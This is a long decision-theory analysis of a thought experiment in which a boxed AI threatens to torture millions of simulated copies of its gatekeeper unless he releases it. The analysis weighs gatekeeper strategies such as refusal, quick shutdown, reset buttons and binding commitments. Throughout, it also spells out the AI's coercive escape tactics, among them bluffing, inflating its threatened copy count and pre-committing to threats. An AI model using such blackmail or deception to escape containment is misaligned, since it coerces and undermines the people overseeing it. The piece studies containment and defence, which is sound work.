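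Many people think the hitchhiker should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where most people think it rational to take both. They suggest that our feelings about the hitchhiker have a moral element, since failing to pay would betray someone who saved his life. If so, intuitions about this case only weakly support FDT. An impartial gatekeeper's intuitions may well favor abandoning his policy, because other people suffer if he sticks to it.

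Another defender replied that the person holding the letter can't be sure the blackmail is real, because they might be a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's forecast, and their decision determines whether they are. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* likewise says that an updateless agent acts as if it can't tell whether it is observing the virus or is part of the researcher's prediction. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

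Dave can't be so sure. Suppose the AI first tests him by simulating a Dave who hears the threat, and threatens the original only if the simulated Dave yields. To keep the sum simple, suppose also that it would create its five million victims only if the original refused, and that they would never hear the threat. Anyone who hears the threat is then either the test or the original. For an impartial follower of CDT, there are two stable answers:

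- If he expects to refuse, he must be the test, since the original would never hear the threat. Refusing costs nothing. If he yielded, the AI would threaten the original, who would refuse, and five million people would suffer.
- If he expects to yield, he is equally likely to be the test or the original. Refusing would save 1,000,000 if he is the test and cost an extra 4,000,000 if he is the original, so he should yield.

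Not being threatened is now an available option in the test, and CDT permits refusing without any appeal to policies. But CDT also permits yielding, whereas updateless reasoning recommends refusing, because a policy of refusing loses nothing and a policy of yielding loses 1,000,000. Schwarz's objection applies fully only if Dave knows that he is the original, as he does in the hostage version.

Some defenders give up the claim that this is a matter of decision theory. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents the same recommendations as a way of cooperating with one's past self. This makes refusing seem less absurd, since many people feel some obligation to stick to earlier plans. But it also leaves Dave free to decide that he owes more to the five million people than to his past self.

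#### Impossible suppositions and changed desires

Schwarz also objects that a follower of FDT has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't in fact give, which is like supposing that 2 + 2 = 5. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false supposition like that, so it isn't clear how the agent could work out what would happen. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory method, and they call working out which things depend on a function's output perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

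Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that he is the kind of person who makes a certain choice, which involves no impossibility. The condition on f/g already works this way, since Dave compares how the AI would treat two kinds of gatekeeper, both of whom could exist.

The suggestion would also avoid a strange result. Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, and who has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to not existing. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, although he already exists. One commenter objected that the father's choice must have been different, since the father's own existence didn't depend on it in the same way. Schwarz replied that the man needs only some reason to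 believe the choice was the same.

Schwarz accepts that a tendency to refuse blackmail can be useful, but he thinks an agent can have it without a new decision theory. Someone too proud to submit would rather be ruined than pay, so CDT itself recommends refusing, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. On the standard numbers, though, CDT would recommend that an impartial gatekeeper refuse in the hostage version only if he assigned giving in itself a disutility of more than 4,000,000, four times that of the AI's release.

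## Disbelieving the AI

Many people who replied to Armstrong's post did not believe the AI. For a personal gatekeeper who follows CDT, doubt can be enough reason to refuse. How much doubt he needs depends on what he doubts and on his rule for self-locating belief. On the standard numbers, in the running-copies version, a thirder should refuse if he thinks it less than 20 per cent likely that the copies exist, while a halfer should refuse if he thinks there is even a one-in-a-million chance that they don't.

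The commenters' main reasons for disbelief were that the AI could not make the copies, that it was lying, and that it would not bother to torture anyone after a refusal.

### Could the AI make the copies?

The AI has talked with Dave for only 23 seconds, through a text terminal. Even at 100 words a minute, he could have typed fewer than 40 words. One commenter compared rebuilding a person from so little small talk to compressing a high-definition film into a few hundred bytes. Greater intelligence wouldn't help much, because many different people could have typed the same 40 words. The AI would need another source of information, such as a scan of Dave's brain, and the same commenter asked why anyone would give it one.

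The AI may also lack the computing power to carry out its threat. Five million copies suffering for a thousand years each adds up to five billion years of experience. To simulate that in one year, the AI would have to run five billion minds at human speed. Simulating only the conversation, at five minutes per copy, takes about 48 years of experience, roughly a hundred-millionth as much. So the AI might be able to put millions of copies of Dave through the conversation and still be unable to torture them as threatened. It could reply, as one commenter suggested, that it will torture them later, once it has escaped by some other route and has better hardware. The torture would then depend on an escape, and Dave can discount the threat by how unlikely he thinks that escape is.

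Dave can't prove that he is the original by pointing out that the computer in front of him is too crude to simulate him. If he is a copy, that computer is part of the simulation, and the one running him may be more powerful. The crude computer is still evidence about whether any copies exist. If the copying is faithful, a copy sees a computer just like the real one and remembers the same specifications. A real machine that weak could not run a copy of anyone, so the AI's claim can be true only if the original, like his copies, has misjudged the hardware. Dave should therefore set p according to how likely he is to have made that mistake.

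The AI could also hide its strength by showing the copies a weaker computer than the one the original sees. But then the copies would not share the original's experiences, so Elga's argument for dividing credence equally would not apply, just as it does not apply to copies with invented lives.

### Would it lie?

The AI can make a false claim in one sentence, and it works as well as a true one if Dave believes it. Without some reason to trust the AI, he should keep p low even if he thinks it could make the copies. Armstrong provides a reason by stipulating, in an added line, that the AI is trustworthy.

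One commenter noted that the AI would have trouble telling everyone the truth. Suppose each copy talks to a simulated AI that claims to be running five million copies of him. If these claims are all true, each of those copies talks to another simulated AI that runs five million more, and so on without end. No finite computer could do this, so at some level the simulated AIs must be lying. Each level holds millions of times as many people as the one above it, so nearly everyone who hears the threat is being lied to.

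The running-copies version avoids the regress if the real AI writes the words on every screen, because "I am running five million copies of you" is then true wherever somebody reads it. Armstrong's own wording is harder to defend. The AI tells its listener that it will create copies if he refuses, but when a copy refuses, the AI tortures him and creates nobody, so what it told him was false. To keep its word to the original, the AI has to repeat that false statement to five million copies. A design rule against ever stating a falsehood would seem to forbid this. Dave would have to know that the AI follows a stranger rule that forbids lying to real people but allows lying to simulated ones.

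### Would it bother?

Torturing the copies after Dave has refused won't change his answer. One commenter pointed out that the AI would do better to use its limited computing time to plan its next attempt. Dave can't see inside the machine, so he would never know whether it had carried out the threat.

An AI that chooses among policies could reason much as an updateless gatekeeper does. If gatekeepers yield only to AIs that carry out their threats, then before the conversation the AI benefits from being that kind, even though the torture is a waste once a gatekeeper has refused. The AI might also bind itself in advance, like the blackmailer in the mechanical blackmail problem, who cannot stop her program once it is running.

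A policy of carrying out its threats helps the AI only if Dave can tell an AI that has the policy from one that is bluffing. If he can't or won't inspect the code, a bluff is just as persuasive and uses fewer resources. Dave could also rely on knowledge of the AI's design principles, because an AI that never breaks its word has to carry out any threat it makes. Armstrong's stipulation therefore removes this doubt along with the suspicion of lying. Without it, Dave should give little weight to the AI's assurance that it has committed itself.

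### How much doubt is enough?

Doubts about the AI's abilities and doubts about its motives affect the calculation differently. Doubting that the AI can make copies lowers p and therefore q, Dave's credence that he is a copy. Doubting that it would torture them makes refusing less dangerous but does not change q, because an AI that sees no point in torture may still have made the copies.

Let p be Dave's credence that the copies exist, and let t be the chance that, if they do, the AI tortures those that refuse. A personal gatekeeper following CDT expects to lose qtT by refusing and (1 − q)R by releasing the AI. He should release it when

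q/(1 − q) > R/(tT).

If he is sure of the torture, t is 1, and he should yield only if the odds that he is a copy exceed a million to one. By the thirding formula, those odds are pN to 1, so a thirder yields when

p > R/(NT) = 0.2.

Since a halfer's q never exceeds p, he reaches odds of a million to one only if he is almost certain of the AI's claim. He yields only when

p > R(N + 1)/(N(R + T)), or about 0.9999992.

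If Dave is sure that the copies exist and doubts only the torture, then q is 0.9999998 under both rules, and the threshold for t is 0.2.

| What Dave doubts | A thirder yields if | A halfer yields if |
|---|---|---|
| That the copies exist | p > 0.2 | p > 0.9999992 |
| That the AI will torture them | t > 0.2 | t > 0.2 |

Suppose Dave has a credence of p = 0.001 that the copies exist and is sure that the AI would torture them. If he is a thirder, his credence q that he is a copy is about 0.9998, so he expects to lose about 1 by refusing and about 200 by releasing the AI. If he is a halfer, q is about 0.001, and he expects to lose 0.001 by refusing and 999,000 by releasing it. He should refuse under either rule. Although the thirder is nearly sure that he is a copy, his odds of 5,000 to one are far short of the million to one needed to justify releasing the AI.

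Armstrong's stipulation matters much more to a halfer than to a thirder. Suppose Dave has read the AI's design documents and believes its claim, but thinks there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that he misunderstood them and there are no copies. A thirder should still release the AI. A halfer expects to lose about 1 by refusing and about 10 by releasing it, so he should refuse.

The thresholds are the same for an impartial gatekeeper who follows CDT. However, a policy of releasing the AI is better for him, judged from the start, whenever pNT is greater than R, that is, whenever p is above 0.2. The thirder's threshold matches this, while the halfer's caution makes the expected total worse.

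A personal gatekeeper who follows EDT refuses whatever p is, because he loses at most 1 by refusing and 1,000,000 by releasing the AI. An impartial one releases it once p exceeds 0.2 if he is a halfer, or about one in 20 million if he is a thirder. The thirder's threshold is lower because he becomes far more confident that the copies exist and then counts the torture of them all.

Dave should also consider that a hostile AI might torture copies that say yes. His choice should depend on how much refusing adds to the risk. If he puts the risk at 50 per cent for a copy that refuses and 40 per cent for one that agrees, t is in effect 0.1, and he should refuse even if he is sure that the copies exist.

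### Should Dave believe a bigger threat less?

The AI can lower a thirder's threshold by claiming to have more copies. With five billion copies, he should yield once p exceeds 0.0002. With the trillion beings in Vice's version, a p of one in a million is enough. This tactic hardly works on a halfer, whose threshold stays above 0.999999 however many copies the AI claims.

Yudkowsky described the general problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill a number of people too large to write out in ordinary digits. A short phrase can name such a number, so the stakes can grow much faster than the claim loses plausibility, and a tiny credence in it can outweigh everything else. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger tries this on the philosopher Blaise Pascal. Pascal at first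 resists sensibly, giving one chance in 1,000 that the mugger would repay ten times the contents of his wallet, and much less that he would repay 2,000 times. Then the mugger claims magic powers and asks Pascal how likely he thinks the mugger is to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in ten quadrillion. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for a wallet worth one, and Pascal hands it over. He would have done better to keep lowering his credence as the promises grew.

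Dave can do this up to a point. A thirder yields when pN exceeds a million, so if p falls at least in proportion to the rise in N, the AI gains nothing by naming a larger number. Some of his doubt should grow in this way. More copies need more hardware, and a larger claim is more likely to be a lie, because only a lying AI would claim more copies than its machine can run. But his doubt that the AI could copy him at all doesn't depend on N, because an AI with one good copy needs only more computing power to run the rest. Suppose he thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that it can copy him. If he is a thirder and the AI claims five billion copies, he should yield when he thinks an AI able to copy him would have more than a one-in-five chance of running that many.

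He also shouldn't make p so small that nothing could raise it. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky objects that someone who did this would still have to disbelieve a stranger who claimed vast powers after the stranger snapped his fingers and made a giant silhouette appear. If the AI recited childhood memories that Dave had never told anyone, he ought to take its claim to have copied him more seriously. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends extreme confidence that such muggers are lying or mistaken as the most promising way to justify keeping one's wallet. It concedes that shrinking credences would still allow some long-shot gambles. A thirder facing five million copies doesn't need such extreme confidence, since a credence of 0.19 is low enough.

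### "You would not negotiate with a copy"

Some commenters argued from the AI's behavior that they must be outside the box. One imagined telling it that a simulation can't release anyone, so the AI would have no reason to negotiate with one. The AI could also claim to be torturing copies without creating any, since the real gatekeeper can't check whether they exist.

The AI has a reason to hold the conversation with copies, because otherwise anyone having it would know that he was the original. But Dave can be unsure whether he is the original even if no copies exist, as long as he thinks they might. The commenter's argument therefore supports a low p without proving that Dave is the original. It is most useful to a halfer, who should refuse if he thinks there is even a one-in-a-million chance that the AI made no copies.

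Another commenter pointed out that an AI able to simulate Dave could also test arguments on copies of him until it found one that worked. Dave might then be in one of these rehearsals. That should make him more confident that he is a copy, but not that refusing is dangerous, since the AI would learn what it wanted from his answer and have no further use for him. Even with five million rehearsals, he should refuse if the chance of torture afterwards is below 0.2.

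A third commenter reasoned that if the AI could torture him, it would already be doing so, since he would give in within ten seconds. But the AI wants the original to give in, and torturing a copy doesn't make that happen. A copy should therefore expect to be as comfortable as the original while he decides.

### Asking for a minute of torture

One commenter proposed a test in which Dave tells the AI to torture him physically for one minute. He will release it if it succeeds and delete it if it fails. A computer with a text terminal could do this only to a simulated Dave, so if he feels no pain, that is supposed to show that he is the original.

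If the gatekeeper asks the AI to hurt him and feels no pain in the next minute, he learns very little about whether he is a copy. The AI has no reason to hurt a copy who asks for it, because he would know from the pain that he was a copy, and his promise to release the AI would be worthless. The AI has also said that it replays the original's experiences, and the original feels no pain during that minute, so a copy would feel none either.

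Let r be the chance that the AI would torture a copy on request. A minute without pain multiplies the odds that Dave is a copy by 1 − r. If he believed the AI at first, those odds started at five million to one. He should refuse if they fall below a million to one, which happens only if r is above 0.8.

The test is safe for the real world, since the original never feels the pain and never has to keep his promise. But a gatekeeper who carries out the test has in effect refused to release the AI. If he is a copy, he tries to delete a simulated AI when the minute is up, and the torture begins. If he is the original, he deletes the real AI, which he could have done without the test.

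## Shutting the AI down at once

Dave can switch the AI off as soon as he reads the threat, without running a test first, and many of Armstrong's commenters said they would. Whether this protects anyone depends mainly on when the AI makes the copies. If it hasn't made them yet, shutting it down fast enough prevents all the torture. If they are already running, Dave is probably one of them, in which case his switch is part of the simulation.

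### Can Dave beat the simulation?

In the hostage version, the AI starts torturing copies only after Dave refuses, so he may be able to shut it down before it finishes. The full torture adds up to five billion subjective years, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ seconds. If Dave takes five seconds to cut the power, the AI can finish only if it simulates about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds of experience every second, equivalent to 30 quadrillion people suffering at once.

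To suffer a thousand subjective years in five seconds, each copy would have to run about six billion times faster than a human. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, think that digital minds with enough hardware could probably run at least thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions. At a million times human speed, a thousand subjective years would take almost nine hours, and each copy would suffer for 58 subjective days in five seconds. The suffering of all five million copies would come to about 800 on the standard scale, compared with 5,000,000 for the full torture and 1,000,000 for releasing the AI.

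An impartial gatekeeper who could only say yes or no would release the AI, but one who can also shut it down should do that instead. Shutting it down is better than releasing it as long as each copy suffers for less than 200 years. If the copies run at a million times human speed, he has an hour and three quarters to act. One commenter accepted that Dave would have to yield to a machine that could finish the torture before he could shut it down, but thought it very foolish to have given such a powerful machine such lax fail-safes.

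Dave may also be able to unplug the AI before it knows he has refused. Another commenter pointed out that the AI can't see a hand moving towards the plug, so it would "cease to exist while still waiting for my answer". The AI could reduce this advantage by treating a second's silence as a refusal.

If Dave deletes the AI instead of just cutting its power, shutdown also removes most of the threat that it will escape some other way and torture copies of him later. The commenter who raised the possibility of later torture added that other AIs with the same goals might carry it out for Dave's AI. Shutting down Dave's AI can't prevent that, but the others would need to know him well enough to copy him, so he can give that threat less weight.

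### When Dave may be a copy

In the running-copies version, a copy who presses the switch has no effect on the real machine, and the AI tortures him because its terms count the press as a refusal. CDT therefore gives the gatekeeper the same verdict on pressing the switch as on refusing aloud. On the standard numbers, he loses about 1 by pressing it and 0.2 by saying yes, so CDT recommends releasing the AI.

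The original gatekeeper's switch, however, is real, and using it shuts off every copy. One commenter reasoned that if he is in the box, "smash the AI" is the output of his algorithm, so the real him will smash it too. Someone who accepts this has less to fear from refusing, because the torture may stop almost as soon as it starts.

This calculation is not from the literature. Let z be Dave's credence that the original will cut the power before the copies have suffered much. If Dave is a copy, his expected loss from refusing falls from 1 to about 1 − z. A personal gatekeeper following CDT should press the switch when 1 − z is below 0.2, which means z is above 0.8. For an impartial one, the threshold for z is only about 0.4, because if he is the original, pressing the switch also rescues the copies that refused.

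CDT therefore allows two stable answers. Dave should press if he is confident that everyone will press, and yield if he expects everyone to yield. EDT gives a single answer, because pressing is evidence that the original presses. Without a switch, EDT recommended that the impartial gatekeeper release the AI. With a switch that works within five seconds, and copies whose torture starts only when he presses, he expects a badness of about 800 for pressing and 1,000,000 for releasing, so he should press.

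In the copies-after-refusal version, the switch can also settle what CDT recommends. Copies exist only if the original refused and the AI then had time to make them. If Dave is sure that he will press the switch and that it is fast enough, he can conclude that he is the original. The commenter who inferred from the AI's wording that he was the original also planned to pull the plug immediately, and that plan is a much better reason to believe it.

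Suppose instead that there is a chance s that the AI makes and tortures the copies before the power fails, and that otherwise it makes none. If Dave is sure he will press, s plays the same role as his credence in the AI's claim. A personal thirder should press if s is below 0.2, and a personal halfer if it is below 0.9999992. Below those thresholds, a firm decision to press is ratifiable, whereas a firm decision to say no without pressing was not. The AI also has to replay five minutes of Dave's experience before a copy can refuse, so no copy will reach that point within five seconds unless the AI runs it at more than 60 times human speed.

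Shutting the AI down quickly also helps the original gatekeeper in the torture-regardless version, because the AI then never creates the victims who would give an impartial gatekeeper his reason to yield.

### The reset button

Yudkowsky replied to Armstrong's post that he always presses "Reset" in situations like this, so he will never find himself in one. Wei Dai objected that the AI could tell the original gatekeeper that it has already simulated him, seen what he will decide, and tortured or spared his copies accordingly, in which case pressing the button would not save any of them.

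If Dave knows that he is the original, Wei Dai's change makes the threat similar to Newcomb's problem. CDT recommends that even an impartial gatekeeper press, because the torture is in the past and releasing the AI would add a harm of 1,000,000 to whatever has happened. Another commenter argued similarly that resetting the AI at least stops it from doing the same thing again. EDT recommends that the impartial gatekeeper release it, because pressing would be evidence that five million copies have suffered. If Dave doesn't know whether he is the original, his situation is the same as in the running-copies version, except that the original can't cut his torture short by pressing the switch.

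Yudkowsky then clarified that pressing the button harms the AI, so any AI that knows him well enough to simulate him also knows that threatening him is pointless. This is the updateless case for refusing, with an added penalty for the AI. He said his reply did not depend on speed, and he accepted that the AI could already have tortured its simulations of him.

The penalty matters because the AI loses very little by threatening a gatekeeper who only says no and walks away. Suppose being free is worth 1 to the AI, being switched off is worth 0, and staying in the box is worth b, its chance of getting out some other way. If a failed threat leaves it in the box, it has a reason to try whenever there is any chance that the gatekeeper will yield. If a failed threat gets it switched off, it should try only when that chance is greater than b. An AI with a 10 per cent chance of getting out later would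 leave Dave alone unless it thought he was more than 10 per cent likely to give in. But an AI that expects its operators to wipe it tomorrow has nothing to lose, so Dave's habit wouldn't deter it.

One commenter concluded that if someone with this habit hears the threat anyway, the AI must be suicidal or unable to simulate him. Suppose Dave starts with even odds that the AI can copy him. He thinks an AI that can copy him would threaten a known button-presser one time in 100, while an AI that can't would always make the threat. After hearing it, his credence that the AI can copy him should fall to about 0.01, well below the 0.2 at which a thirder would yield. This reasoning works only if he really would press the button, because an AI that can simulate him would know if he tended to lose his nerve.

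Someone replied to Yudkowsky that the AI could instead threaten to simulate people who are very similar to him but don't press the button. He could be fairly sure that he wasn't one of them, so they would be hostages, and how soon he shut the AI down would matter again.

### What the threat reveals about the AI

Several commenters thought the threat was the best reason not to release the AI. One reasoned that the AI couldn't torture the real him unless he let it out, and that it had just said it was willing to torture people almost indistinguishable from him for its own gain, so he shouldn't give it the opportunity.

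The danger to Dave hardly affects the calculation, since his own torture would add at most 1 to an R of 1,000,000. But if there is a one-in-2,000 chance that the AI, once free, would do to eight billion people what it threatens to do to the copies, R rises by 4,000,000, and CDT no longer favours release in the running-copies version.

| Badness of release (R) | Cost of refusing | Cost of releasing | Better choice |
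|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Release |
| 5,000,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Neither |
| 8,500,000 | 1.0 | 1.7 | Refuse |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.0 | 200 | Refuse |

Dave might reach such a figure just by treating the threat as evidence that the AI is hostile. Suppose that, before the conversation, he put the badness of releasing a hostile AI at 10,000,000 and that of releasing a safe one at 0, and thought the AI 10 per cent likely to be hostile. That gives the standard R of 1,000,000. If he thinks a hostile AI is 50 times as likely as a safe one to threaten millions of people with torture, then after the threat he should be about 85 per cent confident that the AI is hostile. R is then about 8,500,000, and he should refuse. He should refuse even if a hostile AI were only a little more than nine times as likely to make the threat.

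The AI could respond by claiming nine million copies instead of five. The threat can therefore still work when R is higher, but the AI needs to claim more copies, and Dave may be less inclined to believe the larger claim.

One commenter drew a different lesson, arguing that if Dave had very good reason to believe the AI was friendly, its willingness to threaten millions of people would suggest that its freedom was extremely important, and refusing might be a terrible mistake. Another replied, in effect, that an honest and friendly AI would do better to promise to be benevolent. If the AI never lies and chose a threat over a promise, perhaps it couldn't truthfully make the promise. That inference is good but not conclusive, because the threat is the AI's final argument and Armstrong doesn't describe what it tried in the previous twenty seconds.

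The AI's honesty also protects Dave less than it seems to. In its opening remark, the AI says what will happen if he doesn't release it, but not what will happen if he does. A truthful AI could therefore torture the copies even after being released. Let c be the chance that it would. In the hostage version, an impartial gatekeeper's expected loss is R + cNT if he releases the AI, and NT if he refuses without using the switch. He should refuse if c is above 0.8 on the standard numbers, or above 0.2 if R is 4,000,000. In its second remark, the AI does limit the torture to copies that refuse, but it doesn't say what it would do to the original, or to anyone it simulated later.

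### Is ending the copies a harm?

If five million conscious copies are running when the original cuts the power, he ends five million lives. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, part of a wiki on AI safety, takes the view that programs can be people, and that "stopping and erasing a conscious program is the crime of murder". Bostrom uses the word "mindcrime" for moral harm that an AI does inside its own computations. The commenter who wanted to smash the AI said he would rather accept the deaths of several million copies of himself than have each one tortured for a thousand years or let the AI do what it wants with the universe.

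Dave's two preferences require different judgements about how bad the deaths are. Suppose D is the badness of ending one copy, measured against a badness of 1 for its threatened torture, and ignore the brief torture before the power fails. Death is better than torture if D is below 1, but the shutdown is better than releasing the AI only if 5,000,000 × D is below 1,000,000. D must therefore be below 0.2, which means that ending a copy must be less bad than torturing it for 200 years. Most people would probably agree that it is. If a freed AI would discard the copies anyway, their deaths count equally against shutdown and release, so Dave can ignore them when comparing the two.

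How much a copy loses by dying is also uncertain. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy of a mind might be a new person or just another instance of the original. If each copy is another instance of Dave, the original's survival may preserve almost everything except a few minutes of experience and perhaps some days of agony. If each copy is a new person, an adult mind dies minutes after it began. They suggest that dying young may be an especially large deprivation for someone who could have lived long, but the AI hasn't offered the copies a long life. The alternative for those that refuse is torture, so they lose little by dying unless death is bad in itself.

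If switching off a simulation harmed no one because it had no effect on the copies, running the torture would have no effect on them either, and Dave could ignore the threat. One online commenter compared shutdown to turning off a computer that has printed the first 47 million digits of pi, which has no effect on pi. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively take the opposite view, that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one. On that view, it matters both whether the AI runs the copies and whether Dave stops them.

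The gatekeeper may be able to stop the AI without erasing anyone. One commenter proposed saving the machine's memory so that people with better computers could later rescue the copies and give them enough good years to make up for their suffering. Arbital's *Mindcrime* also includes a proposal for studying consciousness safely that involves storing simulated people instead of discarding them. Storage might be like a coma for the copies, which is how Bostrom and Shulman describe the gap before an emulated person resumes consciousness.

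If Dave can freeze the machine before saving its memory, the copies suffer nothing more during the save. If he can't, and saving takes ten minutes, each copy, running at a million times human speed, suffers for another 19 years. He should accept that delay only if he thinks ending a copy is worse than torturing it for 19 years. The saved file would also contain the AI, so anyone using it to rescue the copies would need a way to run them without running the AI.

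## A standing policy of refusal

Before the AI has studied him, CDT gives a gatekeeper reason to bind himself to a policy of never releasing it under threat, because doing so can cause the AI not to threaten him. Once the AI has finished its forecast, adopting the policy is too late to deter it, and an impartial gatekeeper has good causal reason to give in if he believes the threat. The policy therefore helps him only if he adopts it before the forecast and can't drop it later.

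### Binding before the conversation

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) uses *binding* to mean irrevocably committing oneself to a future course of action. It illustrates the value of binding with a story in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She can safely eat any finite number, but if she eats infinitely many, God expels her from Eden. No single piece makes the difference between finite and infinite, so she does better to eat each piece, and by eating them all she loses Eden. She could avoid this by binding herself at the start to eat only a million pieces. A plan that she could revise wouldn't help, because piece 1,000,001 would tempt her as much as the first did.

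Dave's ordinary resolutions are like Eve's revisable plan. An impartial gatekeeper may firmly resolve to refuse, but once he hears the threat in the hostage version, he still compares 5,000,000 for refusing with 1,000,000 for giving in.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two senses of binding. In the first, the agent has an extra option that settles his later conduct, as Dave would if he could give his release key to a colleague with orders never to return it. In the second, he has the willpower to carry out whatever he plans. Only the first helps a strict follower of CDT, because anyone who carries out a plan that CDT rejects is no longer following CDT. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, adds that a bound person makes no decision when the time comes and executes the plan like an automaton.

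#### How early is early enough?

Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who knows he will face Newcomb's problem should bind himself to taking one box if he can do so before the Predictor acts. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes the same point about the version with transparent boxes, where followers of both CDT and EDT would accept a binding commitment if offered one in time.

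CDT and EDT set different deadlines for committing to refuse. Meacham considers a Predictor who makes her forecast before the participant is born. A follower of CDT can't influence that forecast, so he takes both boxes even if he is able to bind himself to taking one. A follower of EDT would bind himself to one box at any time before he saw the contents, even if the boxes were transparent, because doing so is evidence of a favourable forecast. Dave must therefore bind himself before the AI finishes modelling him under CDT, but only before he hears the threat under EDT. The AI might have foreseen a later commitment, but CDT gives that no weight, as in the retro blackmail problem from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*.

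Dave may not know whether the AI has already modelled him, which would make it too late for a commitment to prevent the threat. Let m be the chance that it has not. Suppose that the AI predicts perfectly, threatens only gatekeepers who would yield, and, if it has already modelled Dave, predicted that he would yield. If Dave is impartial and binds himself to refuse, the expected badness is (1 − m) × 5,000,000, compared with 1,000,000 if he stays unbound. He should bind himself if m is above 0.8.

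CDT would instead recommend a policy with an exception, under which he refuses unless the AI modelled him before he adopted the policy. His expected loss would then be only (1 − m) × 1,000,000, which is lower than if he stayed unbound for any m above zero. But he would need to know when the AI modelled him, and a dishonest AI would always claim that it did so before he adopted the policy.

In the running-copies version, a personal gatekeeper can gain from binding himself even if this doesn't deter the AI, but he must do it before the AI copies him. Every faithful copy is then bound too, so his act causes the original to refuse. Even if he thinks he is equally likely to become any of the 5,000,001 people, he expects to lose about 1 instead of 1,000,000. Once the copies exist, binding himself to refuse has the same effects as refusing, and CDT recommends neither.

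#### Binding against the unforeseen

Most people never expect to guard an AI. Schwarz reports that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn thinks people should bind themselves in advance to take one box in case they ever face Newcomb's problem. Schwarz objects with a scenario called Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new one, but people who have bound themselves to one box in the original get $1,000 and the others get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think either scenario is more likely. One reader replied that people often reward trustworthiness, whereas demons who punish it are rare.

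Schwarz's objection is weaker for a gatekeeper, because he knows which opponent he is preparing for. An AI that wants to escape has little reason to seek out people who will refuse. The gatekeeper can still be wrong about its motives, and the f/g condition for updateless reasoning sets how wrong he can be before refusal stops being the better policy.

A follower of CDT who could bind himself to refuse would be safe from blackmail. Arntzenius and colleagues defend CDT on these grounds, saying that agents like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". Meacham answers that this amounts to saying that such agents would be fine in some other situation. He adds that some rules protect people who can't bind themselves. His example, *cohesive decision theory*, tells an agent to do whatever he would have wanted to bind himself to do, judged by his initial beliefs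 and values. In Dave's case, this gives much the same advice as updateless reasoning.

### The baron and the countess

Armstrong analysed a simpler case of blackmail in *The Blackmail Equation*, a post based on a model that Yudkowsky presented at a workshop. A baron wants a countess to pay him to keep quiet about their affair. Exposure would lower each of their payoffs by 100, and the payment would transfer 10 from her to him. In each cell, the baron's payoff comes first.

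| | Countess pays | Countess doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals the affair | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| Baron stays silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

The baron loses 100 if he reveals the affair, whatever the countess does, so if he chose after her with no prior commitment, he would stay silent and she would pay nothing. He does better by committing beforehand to one of four tactics, each a rule for responding to her choice. For each tactic, he works out what she would do if she knew he had adopted it, then picks the one with the best result for him. The last column shows what happens if she has already committed never to pay.

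| Baron's tactic | Result if she responds to it | Result if she has committed not to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal only if she pays | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Always reveal | −100, −100 | −100, −100 |
| Never reveal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Reveal only if she doesn't pay | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

The baron wins in the middle column because he treats the countess's choice as a response to his tactic, while she treats his tactic as fixed. Armstrong calls this a "superior epistemic vantage" and notes that the Predictor has the same advantage over the participant in Newcomb's problem. The baron could even threaten to turn on an unfriendly AI, since he expects never to have to do it. But if the countess commits first and he knows it, blackmail becomes one of his worst tactics, so he leaves her alone.

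Some of Armstrong's readers objected to the word "first". One argued that an agent's source code fixes its strategy from the start, so it never commits at a particular moment. Another replied that the outcome depends on which party learns of the other's commitment before making its own. On that view, Dave's policy works if the AI considers it before deciding whether to threaten him, and fails if he abandons it after hearing the AI's commitment.

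#### How much a failed threat costs

The baron needs to be very sure of the countess. If she pays with probability y, the threat is worth 10y − 100(1 − y) to him, which is positive only when y is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. More generally, let c be the cost of a failed threat divided by the gain from a successful one. The threat is worth making when

y > c/(1 + c).

The value of c is 10 for the baron but could be tiny for a boxed AI. If c is 0.001, the AI should threaten any gatekeeper who has more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of yielding. A commitment that would easily deter the baron might therefore not deter the AI unless Dave also raises c, for example with Yudkowsky's reset button.

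### Can the AI commit itself too?

One commenter under Armstrong's boxed-AI post argued that a blackmailer could commit itself to threatening people regardless of what they had committed to do. It would carry out the threat against those who refused, and both sides would lose. Whoever made a commitment known first would have the advantage. When others defended the policy of refusal, someone answered "Two can play that game" and wrote out a commitment for the blackmailer to decide whether to threaten a person without considering how that person would respond.

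The reply was that such a blackmailer has a defective algorithm, because the algorithm doesn't achieve what the blackmailer wants. If the gatekeeper refuses anyway, the AI has to carry out five million tortures and stays in its box. The commitment helps the AI only if some gatekeepers yield when they hear about it.

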